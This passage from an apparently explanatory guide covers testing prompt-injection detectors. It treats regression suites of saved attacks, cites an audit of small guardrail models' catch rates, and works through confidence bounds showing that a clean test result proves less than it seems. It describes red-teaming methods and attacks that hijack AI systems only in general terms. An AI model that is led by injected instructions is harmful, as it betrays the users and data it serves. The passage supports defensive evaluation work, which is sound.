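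The company should save every successful attack and rerun the collection after each change to the model, a detector, the system prompt, a tool or the policy, to check whether an old weakness has come back. Developers will have already fixed the weaknesses these attacks exposed, so passing the tests does not show that the system can resist new attacks. After a major change, such as a new main model or access to a new source of documents, testers should try new attacks.

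### What a clean result proves

A small test with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five open models built for fast decisions. They return a probability for each possible answer in a single pass instead of writing text, which makes them attractive as guardrails. The injection test had 125 attacks from an online game and 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which contained words common in attacks.

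The four models with at least 4 billion parameters caught between 69.6% and 95.2% of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, caught only 9.6% of the attacks. The test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to the models.

If a model's true false-positive rate is F, the chance of no false alarms in 125 independent prompts is (1 − F)¹²⁵. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

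F = 1 − 0.025^(1/125) ≈ 2.9%

The simpler rule of 3/n gives 2.4%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. At 6,000 messages a day, a rate of 2.9% would mean 174 false alarms daily, so the result is compatible with anything from an excellent detector to one with too many false alarms to tolerate. For the 50 prompts that resembled attacks, the upper limit is 7.1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,700 harmless messages without a false alarm.

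Even that limit applies only to messages like those in the test, which were 8 to 45 words long. The company also has to test the detector exactly as it will run it. If it plans to save time by asking about injection and pay in one call, it has to test that combined call, because the models changed up to 4% of their answers on the injection test when Delaunay added a second question to the same request.

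By the same arithmetic, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios still allow a true success rate of up to 2.8% in scenarios of that kind. The calculation is even less reliable for human testers, because their attempts build on each other and the next attacker may have a better idea. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it robust. The company's report should therefore describe the testing effort and its result, for example that four testers made 2,100 attempts in 96 hours and no salary data left the system.
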